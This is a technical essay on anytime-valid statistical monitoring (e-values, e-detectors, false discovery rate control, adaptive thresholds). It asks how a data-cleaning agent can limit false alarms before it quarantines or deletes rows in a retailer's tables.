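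In the example, the capital is also a likelihood ratio, since it compares how well rates of 5% and 1% predict the rows. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, when the null hypothesis is a single distribution, every e-value is either a likelihood ratio or no larger than some likelihood ratio. In wider problems, there may be no likelihood to calculate. For example, an e-value can test "the mean is at most 10" for values between 0 and 100 without specifying any distribution. Some likelihood ratios also aren't e-values. If the agent first looks at all the rows and then compares the best-fitting rate with 1%, the ratio can never fall below 1, so its average is above 1 and Ville's inequality no longer applies. The agent may adjust its bet as it learns, but only from rows it has already bet on.

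The probability of a fault depends on how rare the fault is as well as on the e-value, so an e-value of 1,000 does not mean that a fault is 99.9% likely. Suppose one table in 10,000 has the fault, and the invalid rate in such a table is exactly 5%. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and a likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. A ratio of one million raises the probability to 99%. Vovk interprets betting capital on a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which anything above 100 is decisive evidence. For a fault this rare, a ratio of 100 would leave the probability at about 1%, which is too low to justify deleting data.

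### A fault that can start at any row

The single bet works well if the fault is present from the first row, but it loses capital while the data are normal. At a 1% rate the capital typically falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ after 1,000 rows. If the fault starts then, the agent needs about 600 rows to bring the capital back to 1 and another 167 to reach 1,000. Vovk saw the same decline when he ran a more elaborate bet on 9,298 images of handwritten digits. The capital fell to 0.014 when he shuffled the images, whereas it rose from 1 to 4.7 × 10¹⁸ in their original order, which was not random.

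E-detectors, which Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, introduced, solve this by opening a new bet at every row. Let Eₙ⁽ʲ⁾ be the capital after row n from a bet that began with one unit just before row j. The e-detector is the sum

Mₙ = Eₙ⁽¹⁾ + Eₙ⁽²⁾ + … + Eₙ⁽ⁿ⁾,

and the agent raises an alarm when Mₙ reaches 1/α. With likelihood ratios as multipliers this is the Shiryaev–Roberts sum, and taking the largest bet instead of the sum gives a version of the CUSUM. A fault that starts at row 1,001 now meets a fresh bet with its full unit of capital.

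The argument that sets a minimum ARL for the Shiryaev–Roberts sum extends to any e-detector of this kind, and gives an ARL of at least 1/α. Suppose nothing has changed, and let T be the row of the first alarm. If there is some chance that no alarm ever comes, the ARL is infinite and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the agent has opened T bets by the time of the alarm and paid one unit into each. None of these bets has an expected value above the unit paid in, whenever the agent stops. The expected total is therefore no more than the expected number of units:

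E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

The alarm came because M_T was at least 1/α, so E[T] is at least 1/α as well.

This argument does not require the rows to be independent or identically distributed. Before the fault, the invalid rate can vary anywhere between 0 and 1%, as long as each bet stays fair or unfavourable given everything that came before. This is the main advantage over the classical version, whose guarantee requires a known distribution for normal data.

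If the rows after the change are independent, Shin and colleagues also bound the average delay, no matter when the fault starts. For a rate of 5%, their formula limits this delay to 244 rows with a threshold of 1,000 and 412 rows with a threshold of one million.

The same threshold gives a much weaker guarantee for an e-detector than for a single e-process. A threshold of 1,000 limits an e-process to a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it only guarantees that an e-detector has an ARL of at least 1,000 rows. A busy retailer may receive that many rows within minutes, so a threshold of one million is more sensible. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold b has at most a t/b chance of raising a false alarm in its first t rows. With a threshold of one million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 rows is therefore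 at most 1%.

This rules out monitors that have a long ARL but raise many false alarms at the start, such as the CUSUM with a head start. Giving up the head start makes early detection less likely. Ramdas compares e-detectors with a control chart that has an ARL of 100 and a 10% chance of a false alarm on its first check. If the mean is already one standard deviation too high at the start, the chart catches it on that check 39% of the time, while an e-detector with a threshold of 100 does so at most 9% of the time. The chart has to be stricter afterwards, which raises its worst-case delay from 10.8 checks to 11.5. For an agent that writes, a 10% chance of an immediate false alarm seems far too high to justify that early speed.

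Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They treated an average margin of −1 or less as normal and looked for a rise to above +1. They assumed no particular distribution, only that no margin would exceed 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten regular seasons, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

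### When nobody knows the normal rate

The retailer may know only that the invalid rate used to be steady. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Reducing sequential change detection to sequential estimation*, handle this case with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence is an interval, updated after every row, that has at most an α chance of ever excluding the true rate. The agent starts a new confidence sequence at each row and raises an alarm when no rate lies inside all the intervals. This would happen if the older intervals had settled between 0.5% and 1.2% and a recent one lay entirely above 3%.

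Their proof turns each confidence sequence back into a bet, worth 0 as long as the sequence contains the true rate and 1/α once it doesn't. The chance that a sequence ever excludes the true rate is at most α, so the bet's expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, which makes it an e-process. The sum of these e-processes is an e-detector. If the intervals have no rate in common, at least one of them must exclude the true rate, so the sum is at least 1/α. The agent's alarm therefore can't come before the e-detector's, and its ARL is also at least 1/α. The agent doesn't need to know the true rate, which is used only in the proof.

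Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, calculate an e-detector for every candidate normal rate. They raise an alarm only when the smallest e-detector crosses the threshold, which means that no constant rate can explain the data.

Both methods first need a stretch of normal data, as does Huang and Veeravalli's monitor for an unknown mean. For a rise of four percentage points and α = 0.001, Shekhar and Ramdas's delay guarantee applies only after about 700,000 normal rows. In practice, intervals for a rate near 1% should become narrow enough much sooner. No method of this kind can recognise a fault present from the first row, because the agent would take the faulty rate as normal.

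### One corrupt file with 500 invalid rows

If a supplier sends a corrupt file and 500 invalid rows arrive at once, they multiply the capital by 5⁵⁰⁰, or about 10³⁴⁹. Starting from 1, the capital passes 1,000 after five consecutive invalid rows and one million after nine, so the stricter threshold delays the alarm by four rows.

Something is clearly wrong with the file, but the capital measures evidence against one hypothesis, that each row has at most a 1% chance of being invalid whatever came before it. A corrupt file violates this hypothesis because one invalid row makes the next almost certain to be invalid too. Suppose one file in 200 has always arrived corrupt and all files are the same size. Over the long run only 0.5% of rows are invalid, well within the normal range, yet every corrupt file sets off the alarm.

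The agent could still reasonably quarantine the file, but rolling back the whole table or rewriting the import code would treat one accident as 500 separate observations of a lasting change. To test for a lasting change, it should bet on files instead of rows. If at most 1% of files are normally corrupt and the suspected rate is 5%, the multipliers stay the same and the bad file multiplies the capital by 5. This test is slower, because at a true rate of 5% the capital takes about 167 files to reach 1,000, which is a week if files arrive hourly and more than five months if they arrive daily.

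Song makes a similar point about medical records. A test for a change from one patient to the next should shuffle whole patient records, not the individual measurements within them. The right unit to shuffle depends on how the data were generated, which the agent can't determine from the e-value.

### Restarting after an alarm

After an alarm and a repair, the agent resets its capital to 1 and starts a new run. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false alarm within each run, so the chance of at least one false alarm across all runs grows with every restart.

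The agent can restore a lifetime guarantee by dividing the permitted error among the runs, much as Huang and Veeravalli divide it among candidate change-points. A common choice is to give run r the error level

α_r = 6α/(π²r²).

These levels add up to at most α, however many runs there are. For a total of 0.1%, the threshold is 1,645 in the first run, about 164,000 in the tenth and about 16 million in the hundredth. The waiting time rises much more slowly because capital grows exponentially once a fault begins. If the fault is present from the start of the run, the waiting time is 179 rows in the first run, 291 in the tenth and 402 in the hundredth.

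*The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (2026) sets r in the same formula to the time of the restart, and shows that this keeps the expected number of false alarms over all restarts to at most α. The agent would need more data this way, about 850 rows after a restart at row one million. An agent whose bets are fair given everything it has already seen can safely let r count restarts instead.

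The agent must not bet on the same rows twice. After a rollback, the pipeline may reload the rows that caused the alarm, and if the agent uses them in its new bet, it counts old evidence as new.

A similar division of the error gives an e-detector a lifetime guarantee within a single run. Instead of one unit, the agent puts wⱼ units into the bet that starts at row j, and the weights add up to at most 1. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains that the agent starts with one unit in reserve and moves a little of it into each new bet, so the expected value of its total capital never exceeds 1 and Ville's inequality applies to it.

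Bets that start late begin with very little capital. Saha and Ramdas suggest weights proportional to 1/(j(1 + log j)²), which shrink almost as slowly as a finite sum allows. With these weights and a lifetime false alarm probability of 0.1%, a fault that starts at row 10,000 takes about 515 rows to detect, and one that starts at row one million takes about 645. An e-detector with equal bets and an ARL of 1,000 needs about 167 rows in both cases.

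If the engineers care only about how often false alarms happen, they can restart an e-detector at the same threshold every time. Vovk proves that, for Shiryaev–Roberts monitors of this kind with threshold c, the long-run share of checks that raise a false alarm is at most 1/c. A long ARL after each restart wouldn't be enough to prove this. He describes a sequence of alarms in which the expected gap is always c, but the gaps are so uneven that from some point on every check raises an alarm.

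### What the guarantee costs

A test designed for a fixed sample size is more likely to detect a problem at that size than one that allows constant checking. Suppose the engineers allow a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and plan to look once, after 100 rows. They can act on six or more invalid rows, and they will catch a 5% rate of invalid rows 38% of the time. The single bet with a threshold of 1,000 catches that rate by row 100 only 25% of the time, but it lets the agent act earlier if the evidence is strong enough or continue past row 100 if it isn't. A team that receives one batch a month and checks it once doesn't need this flexibility and should probably choose the fixed test.

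The agent also has to decide what to bet on. The table gives the approximate number of rows needed to reach 1,000, ignoring overshoot, when the fault is present from the start.

| True invalid rate | Bet on 5% | Bet on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Capital shrinks | 1,765 |
| 3% | 835 | 525 |
| 5% | 167 | 167 |
| 10% | 56 | 48 |
| 20% | 24 | 16 |

A bet on 5% works reasonably well against larger faults but is nearly useless below a rate of about 2.5%, where its capital shrinks on average even though the rate is abnormal. The agent can hedge by dividing its unit of capital equally among bets on 2%, 5% and 20%, because an average of e-processes is also an e-process. The total is always at least a third of the best bet's capital, so at a true rate of 5% hedging requires at most 27 extra rows.

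Choosing the best bet after seeing the results invalidates the evidence. Vovk tested 740 records of absences at a Brazilian courier company for signs that the pattern had changed. His first bet ended with a capital of 100.5, and a version with different settings reached 3,447. Either figure is valid evidence if the analyst fixed the settings in advance. An agent that tries many settings on the same data and reports the largest capital has no guaranteed limit on false alarms.

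The guarantee also depends on stating the normal range correctly. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) requires a monitor to limit false alarms under every process consistent with the stated model, but the guarantee doesn't cover processes outside that model. Suppose the retailer states a limit of 1%, but 3% of rows from one old warehouse have always been invalid because it leaves out postcodes. The bet on 5% then reaches 1,000 after about 835 rows although nothing has changed, and one million after about twice as many, so a higher threshold only delays the false alarm.

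Engineers who are unsure of the limit can raise it, but detection then takes longer. If they allow up to 2% of rows to be invalid, an invalid row multiplies the capital by 2.5 instead of 5. At a true rate of 5%, the capital then takes about 424 rows instead of 167 to reach 1,000.

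## Monitoring many tables and columns at once

Suppose the retailer has 500 tables and checks each one every hour. Each table's monitor has an ARL of 10,000 hours, so it raises a false alarm about once every 14 months. If the monitors are independent and nothing is wrong, the 500 together raise one about every 20 hours. With a separate monitor for each of 20 columns per table, there is a false alarm every hour.

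To get back to one false alarm in 10,000 hours across all 500 tables, the engineers would need to give each monitor an ARL of five million hours, or about 570 years. By the logarithmic rule, this adds only about 12 checks to the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation, and about 50 for a shift of half a standard deviation. But tables are seldom independent, and correlation makes false alarms come in bursts, although their average number stays the same. A public holiday, for example, can set off fifty monitors in the same hour.

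### Counting false detections

The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that the monitors falsely detect a change in at least one table. Controlling it suits agent actions for which a single mistake is unacceptable, such as deleting rows that nobody can restore.

The expected number of false detections is the mean of V. This measure suits writes that take about the same effort to undo each time. If an engineer needs an hour to release a wrongly quarantined batch, the team can decide how many such hours it can spare in a month.

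The false discovery rate (FDR) is the mean of V/R, the fraction of detections that are false, with V/R set to zero when there are no detections. It suits writes where the benefit of the correct ones can outweigh the harm of the mistaken ones, such as moving suspect batches to a review queue.

V/R is never above 1 and is zero whenever V is zero, so the FDR can't exceed the FWER. The FWER can't exceed the expected number of false detections. If no table has changed, every detection is false and V/R is either 0 or 1, so the FDR equals the FWER.

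An FDR of 10% is an average over many runs. A procedure can meet it with one false detection in ten on every run, or with nine runs that have no false detections and a tenth in which every detection is false.

The FWER is hard to keep low for long. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, consider controlling it too conservative for long streams. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) instead limits the FWER within a moving window of time and sets the thresholds by simulation. A limit of 1% per week would still permit a false deletion about every two years.

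### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

Bonferroni's method keeps the FWER of K tests at or below α by running each test at level α/K. For 500 tables and an FWER of 5%, a table is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0001 or lower. The chance of flagging at least one unchanged table can't exceed the sum of the chances of flagging each one, so the method works however the tables depend on each other. The expected number of false detections equals that sum, so it is also at most 0.05. With e-values, the threshold is K/α, or 10,000 in this example.

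Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, from 1995, controls the FDR instead:

1. Sort the K p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with kα/K, for every k from 1 to K.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and report a change in the k tables with the smallest p-values.

For ten tables and an FDR of 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.1. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.004, 0.025 and 0.028 and the rest are above 0.1. The third is below its limit of 0.03, so the procedure reports all three changes, even though 0.025 is above its own limit of 0.02. Bonferroni at 10% would report only the first.

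The limits come from estimating the share of detections that are false. If the agent monitors K tables and reports every one with a p-value of at most c, it should expect at most cK false detections. If it reports k tables, the false share is roughly cK/k at most, which is no more than α when c is at most kα/K.

This reasoning can fail when tables depend on each other in complicated ways. Benjamini and Hochberg's guarantee covers independent p-values and some forms of positive dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction covers any form of dependence. For K tables, it divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 2.9 for ten tables and 6.8 for 500.

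### Ranking e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020) found in *False discovery rate control with e-values* that e-values don't need this correction. Their procedure, e-BH, finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα). It then reports a change in the k tables with the largest e-values.

For ten tables and an FDR of 10%, the k-th largest e-value has to reach 100/k. Suppose the e-values are 120, 60 and 30, with the rest below 10.

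| k | k-th largest e-value | Required (100/k) | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 33.3 | No |
| 4 to 10 | Below 10 | 25 down to 10 | No |

The largest k that passes is 2, so the agent reports two changes.

The proof limits how much each unchanged table can add to the false share of detections. An unchanged table with e-value e is among the k detections only if e is at least K/(kα), or equivalently, if ekα/K is at least 1. Each false detection adds 1/k to the false share, so this table adds at most eα/K. This limit doesn't depend on k, the only quantity that involved the other tables, so the bound holds even when tables are dependent. The expected value of e is at most 1, so each unchanged table adds at most α/K on average. If K₀ tables are unchanged, the FDR is at most αK₀/K, the bound given in *Elementary proofs of several results on false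 discovery rate* (2022). With α = 10% and eight unchanged tables out of ten, the bound is 8%.

The e-values don't each have to be valid on their own. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) notes that the proof works as long as the e-values of the unchanged tables add up to at most K on average.

Many of a company's tables draw on the same few sources, so dependence is normal and e-BH is a natural choice for the retailer. It is less useful when the monitors produce only p-values. Under the conversion in Vovk's paper, a p-value must be as low as 0.000025 to give an e-value of 100, which is 400 times stricter than the 0.01 that Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure requires for a single detection. Wang and Ramdas acknowledge that e-BH will usually detect no more than the older procedure when only p-values are available.

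### One fault in many places

A fault sometimes leaves only weak evidence in each of several tables. The average of several e-values is itself an e-value, even if the e-values are dependent, so the agent can use it to test whether any table has changed. For ten tables at the 10% level, the sum of the e-values has to reach 100. If two tables have e-values of 60 and 45 and the rest are near zero, the sum passes 100, although e-BH detects nothing. The agent has good evidence of a change somewhere, which may be enough to alert an engineer, but it doesn't know which table to repair.

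The best way to combine evidence from many tables depends on how widely the fault has spread. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a change of fixed total strength in 1, 25, 50 or all 100 of 100 streams. Methods that ignore weak evidence from individual streams detected the change fastest when it affected only one stream. A method that pools evidence across streams improved as the change affected more of them. An engineer who expects one supplier's feed to break should choose a different method from one who expects a currency error in every price column.

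Averaging also works within a table. If one of 20 columns has an e-value of 2,000 and the others have e-values of zero, the table's e-value is 100.

### Spending from an error budget

Procedures that rank all the results can't run until every result is available. An agent that acts hour by hour has to decide on each p-value before it knows the next, as Gang, Sun and Wang (2020) point out in *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control*. The same applies to an agent that investigates one suspicion after another. For this reason, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026) argue in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* that LLM agents that generate and test their own hypotheses need statistical guardrails.

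Online FDR control, which began with Foster and Stine's alpha-investing in 2008, gives the agent an error budget. Each test has its own significance level, which draws on the budget, and each discovery restores some of it. In LORD, a common version, the levels used so far may add up to at most α times the number of discoveries, or to α before the first. With a target of 10%, the budget might start at 0.05 and grow by 0.05 after the first discovery and by 0.1 after each later one. The sum of the levels estimates the number of false discoveries, so dividing it by the total number of discoveries estimates the share that are false.

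This works badly when real anomalies are rare. An agent that starts with 0.05 and discovers nothing for 10,000 hours can test at an average significance level of only 0.000005, and its later levels will be lower still. Eventually it can't detect anything, which statisticians call alpha-death.

Rebjock and colleagues avoid alpha-death by letting the agent forget. They multiply the weight of each past decision by a factor δ at every step, so with δ = 0.99 a detection 100 steps old counts for about 37% of a new one. Old spending fades too, and the level never has to fall below

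αη(1 − δ),

where η is a small constant that they add to the number of detections to keep the ratio stable. With α = 0.1, δ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, the minimum is 0.0001 however long ago the last discovery was.

The tests used simulated series of 20,000 values, with 0.01% to 90% of the values anomalous and an FDR target of 10%. As anomalies became rarer, the ordinary methods stopped finding any, while those with decaying memory still found a substantial share. More of the decaying-memory methods' detections were false over the whole series, but the decaying version of the FDR stayed under control. For the same share of false detections, these methods found about as many anomalies as a fixed p-value threshold would have, but they let an engineer set the target beforehand, without labelled anomalies.

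The methods did worse on real server data. None of them kept the ordinary FDR close to its target, although the decaying FDR came much closer. This may be partly because Rebjock and colleagues used the smallest p-value across the several dimensions measured at each time stamp, which tends to be too low even when nothing is wrong.

P-values can also depend on earlier ones. When each depends only on those from the previous L steps, Rebjock and colleagues delay the reward for every discovery by L steps. This controls only a modified FDR, which is roughly the expected number of false detections divided by the expected number of all detections. For an agent that writes, the modified FDR can differ greatly from the ordinary FDR. If the agent makes one false write on each of nine days and 90 correct writes on the tenth, the modified FDR is 9 out of 99, or 9%, but the average daily share of false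 writes is 90%.

### Budgets with e-values

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, control the ordinary FDR under dependence by using e-values in place of p-values. An unchanged stream's next e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given all the decisions so far, but the data can otherwise depend on the past in any way. Their method e-LORD tests the t-th e-value against 1/αₜ and keeps the sum of

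αₜ/(Rₜ₋₁ + 1)

at or below α, where Rₜ₋₁ is the number of earlier detections.

Discoveries don't restore any of the budget under this rule, but they reduce how much of it later tests use. After four detections, a test at level 0.005 uses only 0.001 of the budget. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about restoring budget after detections because, in dependent data, one false detection can make another more likely. In their simulations with correlated values and a target of 5%, the p-value method SAFFRON greatly exceeded the target, while e-LORD stayed within it. e-LORD also detected far more than e-LOND, an earlier method whose basic levels follow a schedule fixed in advance.

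Another test of e-LORD used New York taxi passenger counts, recorded every half hour from July 2014 to January 2015. The data contain five known unusual periods, including Thanksgiving and a snowstorm. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, e-LORD flagged 47 points, four of which (8.5%) were outside these periods. The older e-LOND flagged 33 points, two of which were outside.

An agent might make one write per event rather than one per half hour, and a larger share of its writes would then be mistaken. The 43 correct flags belong to at most five events. If the four false flags came on separate occasions, four of nine writes would be mistaken. The engineers should therefore count detections in the same units as the writes.

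Xu and colleagues improved e-LOND so that it never detects less than before and sometimes detects more, under any dependence between the e-values. They control the expected value of the highest share of false alarms the agent ever reaches. This guarantee is strong for an agent that may act at any moment, but it involves a tradeoff.

### Why a finite ARL rules out worst-case FDR control

In *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that no monitor can combine a finite ARL with a useful limit on the worst-case FDR. Their argument has four premises:

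1. The ARL is finite, which means that if no table ever changes, the expected time until the first detection in any table is finite.
2. If that expected time is finite, the first detection is certain to come sooner or later.
3. If no table has changed, every detection is false, so the false share at the first detection is 100%.
4. The agent may stop monitoring and act at the first detection.

The worst-case FDR is therefore 1, and so is the worst-case FWER, since the FWER is never lower than the FDR. The argument doesn't depend on how the monitor works or how high its thresholds are. Dandapanthula and Ramdas call the result obvious in hindsight, but it is easy to overlook when the FDR is measured at a fixed time.

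With Rebjock and colleagues' minimum level set to 0.0001, a table that never changes still gives a false alarm about once in 10,000 checks. Their decaying FDR stays low at any fixed time because there has usually been no recent detection. But an agent that writes on every alarm acts only after a detection, and if the table never changes, every one of those detections is false.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by proving a guarantee that drops the first premise. If no table ever changes, the highest false share reaches 1 at the first detection, so limiting its expected value to 10% means that at least 90% of runs never have a detection, which makes the ARL infinite. Alpha-death is hard to avoid for the same reason, since an agent that can never exceed a fixed chance of error has to become stricter over time.

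The worst case may be unrealistic, because in a real company some tables do break. An engineer who knows how often they break can use that information in a test. Halme and Koivunen describe Shiryaev's test, which starts from a probability distribution for the change-point and updates the probability of a change after each observation. If the agent acts only when this probability reaches 90%, at most 10% of its alarms are false on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test assumes that a change will come eventually and that its timing follows a known distribution. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that earlier such methods for many streams also assumed that the streams were independent and had the same distribution of change-points. A shared distribution seems unlikely for a mix of new and well-tested tables.

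### Error divided by waiting time

For engineers who want a finite ARL and have no such distribution, Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose to control the error over patience. This is the largest value of

FDR at the stopping time / expected stopping time

over all possible change-points and stopping rules. If it is at most α, the FDR at any stopping time is at most α times the expected wait.

Their procedure runs an e-detector on each of the K tables and applies the e-BH rule to the current values at every check, so flagging k tables requires the k-th largest value to be at least K/(kα). The proof follows the one for e-BH, except that the expected value of an unchanged table's e-detector is bounded by the expected waiting time instead of by 1.

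Suppose the retailer sets α to 0.00001 per hour for its 500 tables. The agent stops at the first detection or after 720 hours, about a month, whichever comes first. Its expected wait is therefore at most 720 hours, and the FDR is at most 0.72%, whether no tables change or 50 do. To detect a change in one table without evidence from the others, that table's e-detector has to reach 50 million, compared with 100,000 if the retailer monitored only one table. The higher threshold adds about 12 hours to the detection delay for a shift of one standard deviation.

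The guarantee weakens as the agent's expected wait grows. It limits the FDR to 10% for a rule with an expected wait of 10,000 hours, but sets no limit at 100,000 hours. If the agent waits for the first detection and nothing ever changes, the guarantee ensures only an ARL of at least 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The expected wait is an average over all runs, so coming after only ten hours doesn't make an alarm more reliable.

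One table also must not reveal rows that another has yet to receive. Suppose a raw order table receives each row an hour before its cleaned copy does. An agent that watches both can choose when to stop based on rows the copy doesn't have yet, so an e-detector that is valid for the copy alone may no longer be valid. The engineers could monitor only one of the two tables or delay the evidence from the raw table by an hour.

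In their simulations, Dandapanthula and Ramdas found far fewer false detections than with separate uncorrected monitors, and only slightly longer delays. They acknowledge that the thresholds may be too strict for some uses, and suggest lower ones that reach the desired ARL in simulation. Lower thresholds correspondingly weaken the limit on error over patience.

Engineers who can accept an infinite ARL can instead feed e-processes into the same procedure. This keeps the FDR at or below α at any stopping time, however long monitoring has run, but the worst-case detection delay has no limit.

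### FDR as a licence to write

An FDR guarantee covers a whole set of detections, but an agent writes to one table at a time. In the example with e-values of 120, 60 and 30, the table with 60 counts as a detection only because another table has 120. If it were the only detection among the ten tables, it would need 100. If the agent repairs the first table and resets its e-value to zero, the second no longer passes, even though its e-value is still 60. Whether the agent may write to the second table can therefore depend on which one it repairs first.

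Dandapanthula and Ramdas call this piggybacking. They simulated 50 streams, of which ten changed at step 100 and another ten at step 500. Their procedure took 340 steps to detect all the changes in the first group but only 247 for the second, because the existing detections had lowered the threshold. The second ten had changed just as much as the first, so the lower threshold was useful in this case. If they had not changed, it would have made false detections more likely.

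Gang and colleagues describe an error budget that measures how much room confident detections leave for doubtful ones. For each test, they estimate the probability that the item is normal, and they keep the average of these probabilities over all detections at or below the target. With a target of 10%, a detection with a 2% chance of being false adds 8 percentage points to the budget, and one with a 25% chance subtracts 15. If this average were the only limit, ten detections with a 1% chance each would leave enough room for an eleventh that is certain to be false. Their full method adapts its threshold over time to prevent this.

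Borrowing makes sense if the agent only decides which tables an engineer should look at. A list of 50 tables with about five false entries is worth the engineer's time, and it doesn't matter much which five are false. Borrowing may also make sense for quarantine, as long as someone releases the sound batches soon. But if the agent deletes rows from all 50 tables, about five sound tables lose data, and the correct deletions in the other 45 don't restore it.

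The guarantee also doesn't carry over to subsets of the list. Suppose the agent quarantines batches in 45 of the 50 tables and deletes rows in the other five. If every quarantine is correct and every deletion is wrong, the false share is still exactly 10%. This could easily happen if the monitor is least accurate on the faults that seem to call for deletion.

### Separate budgets for separate writes

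These objections are much weaker if the engineers put each type of write in its own family, with its own error measure and limit. The retailer could allow an FDR of 10% for quarantines and an FWER of 0.1% for deletions. With 500 tables in each family, the k-th largest e-value has to reach 5,000/k for the agent to quarantine k tables, while a table needs an e-value of 500,000 before the agent can delete from it. Strong evidence in one table can lower the threshold for quarantining another but not for deleting from it. If the evidence comes from e-processes, both limits hold whenever the agent chooses to act.

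The stricter threshold doesn't take much longer to reach. With the bet on a 5% rate of invalid rows, moving from the threshold of 5,000 to the threshold of 500,000 takes about 110 more rows. The agent can quarantine the batch at the lower threshold and continue to collect evidence until it reaches the higher one. Even then, it needs a separate reason to think deletion is the right repair.

Smaller families have lower thresholds. If the engineers allow deletions in only 20 tables, each table needs an e-value of 20,000 instead of 500,000. The lower threshold is justified when the agent's permissions are limited, but it may also tempt engineers to split one large family into many small ones, and the risks then add up. Five deletion families with an FWER of 0.1% each have a combined limit of 0.5%. If nothing has changed, 20 independent quarantine families with an FDR of 10% each can have as high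 as an 88% chance of at least one false detection.

The engineers also have to define the families before the agent sees the data. If the agent could assign a table to a family afterwards, it could pick the family with the lowest threshold, or create a family containing only that table, in which an e-value of 1,000 is enough for a deletion.

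## When normal data keep changing

All the monitors so far rely on a fixed description of normal data, such as a mean or a limit of 1% invalid rows, which soon becomes wrong when a business grows. Suppose the retailer's daily orders average 10,000 with a standard deviation of 500, and sales grow by 1% a month. After five months the average has risen by one standard deviation, and a three-sigma chart that used to raise a false alarm every 370 days now raises one about every 44 days. After ten months it raises one every five or six days.

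Engineers can allow for seasons by comparing each December with earlier ones, but a young company has only a few Decembers to compare. A new product has no history. When the retailer starts selling garden furniture, the average price and parcel weight jump on launch day even though every record is correct.

### Correlated observations

Correlation between successive observations causes extra false alarms even when the average stays the same. Suppose half of each hour's deviation in orders carries over to the next hour, and the retailer tests the average of each day's 24 hourly counts. The standard deviation of that average is about 1.68 times what the formula for independent values gives. Limits set three standard deviations from the mean using that formula are only 1.78 actual standard deviations away, so false alarms occur on 7.5% of days instead of 0.27%.

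Correlation between successive values can raise the false alarm rate, by an amount that depends on the test. In BioProcess International's *run rules with autocorrelated data for continued process verification*, a set of four common control chart rules gives a false alarm 0.87% of the time with independent data and 2.30% of the time when successive values have a correlation of 0.5. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) finds the same pattern in a chart that tracks two measurements together. The chart's average run length (ARL), which is the average number of samples until a false alarm, is 370 for independent data and falls as the dependence grows.

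Monitoring prediction errors instead of raw values can restore the false alarm rate, but it slows detection. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) derives what a jump looks like in such errors. If half of each deviation carries over to the next value, the first error after the jump shows the full jump, but every later error shows only half, because the prediction already includes the other half. Each later error then provides about a third as much evidence as an independent value would. The method also needs a stretch of unchanged data to estimate the correlation, so it still depends on a fixed description of normal data.

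Some engineers shuffle past values to see how a monitor behaves when nothing has changed. Song warns against shuffling single observations from a correlated series, because this destroys the correlation, and lists resampling whole blocks as one alternative. A fault can also change only the correlation. If a cache starts to return some hourly counts twice, a histogram of the counts may look the same, and the fault shows only when successive values are compared.

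### A threshold that follows the data

The usual remedy for a moving normal range is a moving threshold. Let sₜ be the score of check t, with higher scores for stranger data. The monitor raises an alarm when sₜ is above the threshold qₜ, and then adjusts the threshold:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(eₜ − α).

Here eₜ is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 10% and η = 0.05, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a check without an alarm lowers it by 0.005, so nine checks without an alarm cancel the increase from one alarm. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced a closely related rule that adjusts the significance level instead of the threshold.

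To see why the alarm rate stays at α, add up the adjustments over T checks. All the intermediate thresholds cancel, which leaves

q_{T+1} − q₁ = η × (number of alarms − αT).

Dividing by ηT gives

alarm rate − α = (q_{T+1} − q₁)/(ηT).

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as long as the threshold stays within some range, which it must if all scores lie between 0 and B. Above B there are no alarms, so the threshold falls, and below 0 every check raises an alarm, so it rises. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026), the alarm rate then differs from α by at most (B + η)/(ηT). For scores up to 10 and η = 0.05, this limit is about 2 percentage points after 10,000 checks and 0.2 after 100,000.

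The derivation assumes nothing about how the data arise, so the result holds for seasonal data, correlated data and even data chosen by a saboteur. But for the same reason, the long-run alarm rate doesn't show whether the data are sound. It is about 10% both when every batch is sound, so that all the alarms are false, and when every batch is faulty, so that about nine faults in ten raise no alarm. In both cases, an agent that writes after every alarm would write after about a tenth of all checks.

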